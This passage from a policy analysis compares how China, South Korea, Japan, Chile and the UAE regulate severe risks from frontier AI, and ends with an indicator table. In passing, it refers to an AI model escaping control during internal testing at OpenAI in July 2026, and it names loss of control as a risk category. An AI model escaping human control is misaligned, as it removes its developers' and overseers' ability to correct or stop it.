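None of the 31 risks is specifically about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control, although an official could classify the first under national security. The document mentions both as longer-term concerns but sets no test for either. A voluntary national framework from September 2025 also discusses weapons and loss of control. China's formal commitment on severe risks has therefore grown, but the checks that can keep a product off the market still mostly concern the content it generates.

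The Interim Measures also exclude systems that a company has not offered to the public in China. They would not cover an escape during internal testing, like OpenAI's in July 2026, although general cybersecurity law might apply.

A government that strictly enforces rules against political content is protecting something it already values, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would delay a prized model because of a cyber risk. A researcher who counted all of the CAC's actions would find a very active regulator and could easily draw the wrong conclusion about China's commitment to AI safety. It would be better to code each action by the harm it addressed and count only those that concern severe risks.

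Chinese officials can keep a public AI service off the market, and according to press reports in 2024 they questioned models directly before approving them. China may therefore rely less on developers' word about content than any other government considered here. It could use the same process to require tests for dangerous capabilities, so a lack of legal power would be a poor excuse for not requiring them. Blocking a leading model from DeepSeek or Moonshot because of such capabilities would be strong evidence of commitment. The authorities may also deal with severe risks without publicising it, so most indicators should be left blank rather than scored zero.

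### South Korea's threshold and duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires more on severe risks than China's filing rules do, but it may apply to very few models. Its Enforcement Decree reserves the strictest safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues explain that the model must also be state of the art and pose a sufficiently severe risk. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and a model above it is presumed to carry systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's.

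When the Act took effect, the science ministry reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions. By that count, coverage is undefined because its denominator is zero. Outside estimates already put a few models above the computing threshold, so another researcher might get a different denominator.

A developer that qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. Other duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with generative AI, apply more widely. But Schwab and colleagues found that the Act names no catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. They also count the Act's article on certification as a binding evaluation duty on developers, but write elsewhere that no country outside the EU has such a duty.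 The second statement seems more accurate, because the article only expects operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain certification.

Neither the Act nor the decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The financial regulator's guidelines ask financial companies to report them immediately, but the guidelines are voluntary and set no consequence for failing to report. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice that might fill part of this gap for operators above the computing threshold. Until it does, no incident can be included in the response rate, however serious it is.

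### What South Korea's grace period does

The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so none should be issued before late January 2027. It also said it would hold back from investigations except in serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

There is a good case for delaying fines. The Act introduced new categories, and many Korean start-ups have no compliance staff to interpret them. The draft notice shows that officials were still writing some of the rules months after the law took effect, so early fines could have punished companies for guessing wrong. The EU also gave providers of general-purpose models a year to prepare. A ministry that used the time to publish guidance and hire people who can test models would be better able to enforce the Act afterwards.

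The argument against South Korea's delay in enforcement is that companies may come to expect another. The EU set in law the date its enforcement powers would begin, but South Korea's delay is for "at least a year", so the ministry can extend it without asking parliament. The ministry also wants a strong domestic AI industry, and will still have that reason to be lenient in 2027.

South Korea's fines hardly matter to the largest developers. The maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 15 million euros. A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. That order, rather than the fine, could force the company to change or suspend a service.

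This makes the pause on investigations more worrying than the pause on fines. Officials learn how developers work by asking them questions, which they can do without punishing anyone. If the ministry asks few questions before 2027, it will have postponed some of the work that was supposed to justify the delay.

The number of formal steps under the Act has to stay blank for now. A ministry that prefers to give advice during a grace period may settle matters without a public record, so the lack of one doesn't prove inaction. In 2023, South Korea's privacy regulator used an older law to fine OpenAI, a frontier developer, 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) over a leak of users' data, but we can't infer from that case how the ministry will apply a safety rule.

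### Practice without binding law in Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates

Governments can also get companies to do more than the law requires. Schwab and colleagues found no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and firms that want government contracts have to meet its testing requirements. In Chile, industry at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues learned of these practices from a few experts rather than from the texts, so an index built on documents would have missed them. These suppliers, shops and banks all depend on local customers or licences. A frontier developer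 based abroad, such as OpenAI, has less to lose by ignoring such guidance, so the same pressure may not work on it.

### Filling in the indicators

The table covers severe risks from frontier models and leaves out enforcement that concerns only content. "Undefined" means the country has no rule, or no covered developer, from which to calculate a value. Britain's figure for resources is the institute's annual budget before the October increase, divided by three, the number of developers known to have shared models.

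| Indicator | Britain | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Undefined; three developers known to have shared models by agreement | Blank; 346 services had filed by March 2025 | Undefined if no model qualifies, as the ministry reportedly believed in January 2026 |
| Use of powers | Undefined | Blank | Blank |
| Response rate | Undefined | Blank | Undefined; no duty to report incidents in the Act or decree |
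| Lag | Undefined | Blank | Undefined |
| Escalation | Undefined | Blank | Blank |
| Own-rule share | 0, since there is no such rule | Blank | Blank |
| Resources | About £22 million a year per developer; staff blank | Blank | Blank |
| Late deadlines | Blank | Blank | Fines deferred by at least 12 months |
| Checked claims | Blank; more than 30 models tested by December 2025 | Blank; officials reportedly test answers for content | Blank |
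| Influential findings | Probably 1, the November letter; total unknown | Blank | Blank |
| Compelled access | None | Approval needed for many public services; no access to unreleased models under the filing rules | Power to investigate and demand documents; use blank |
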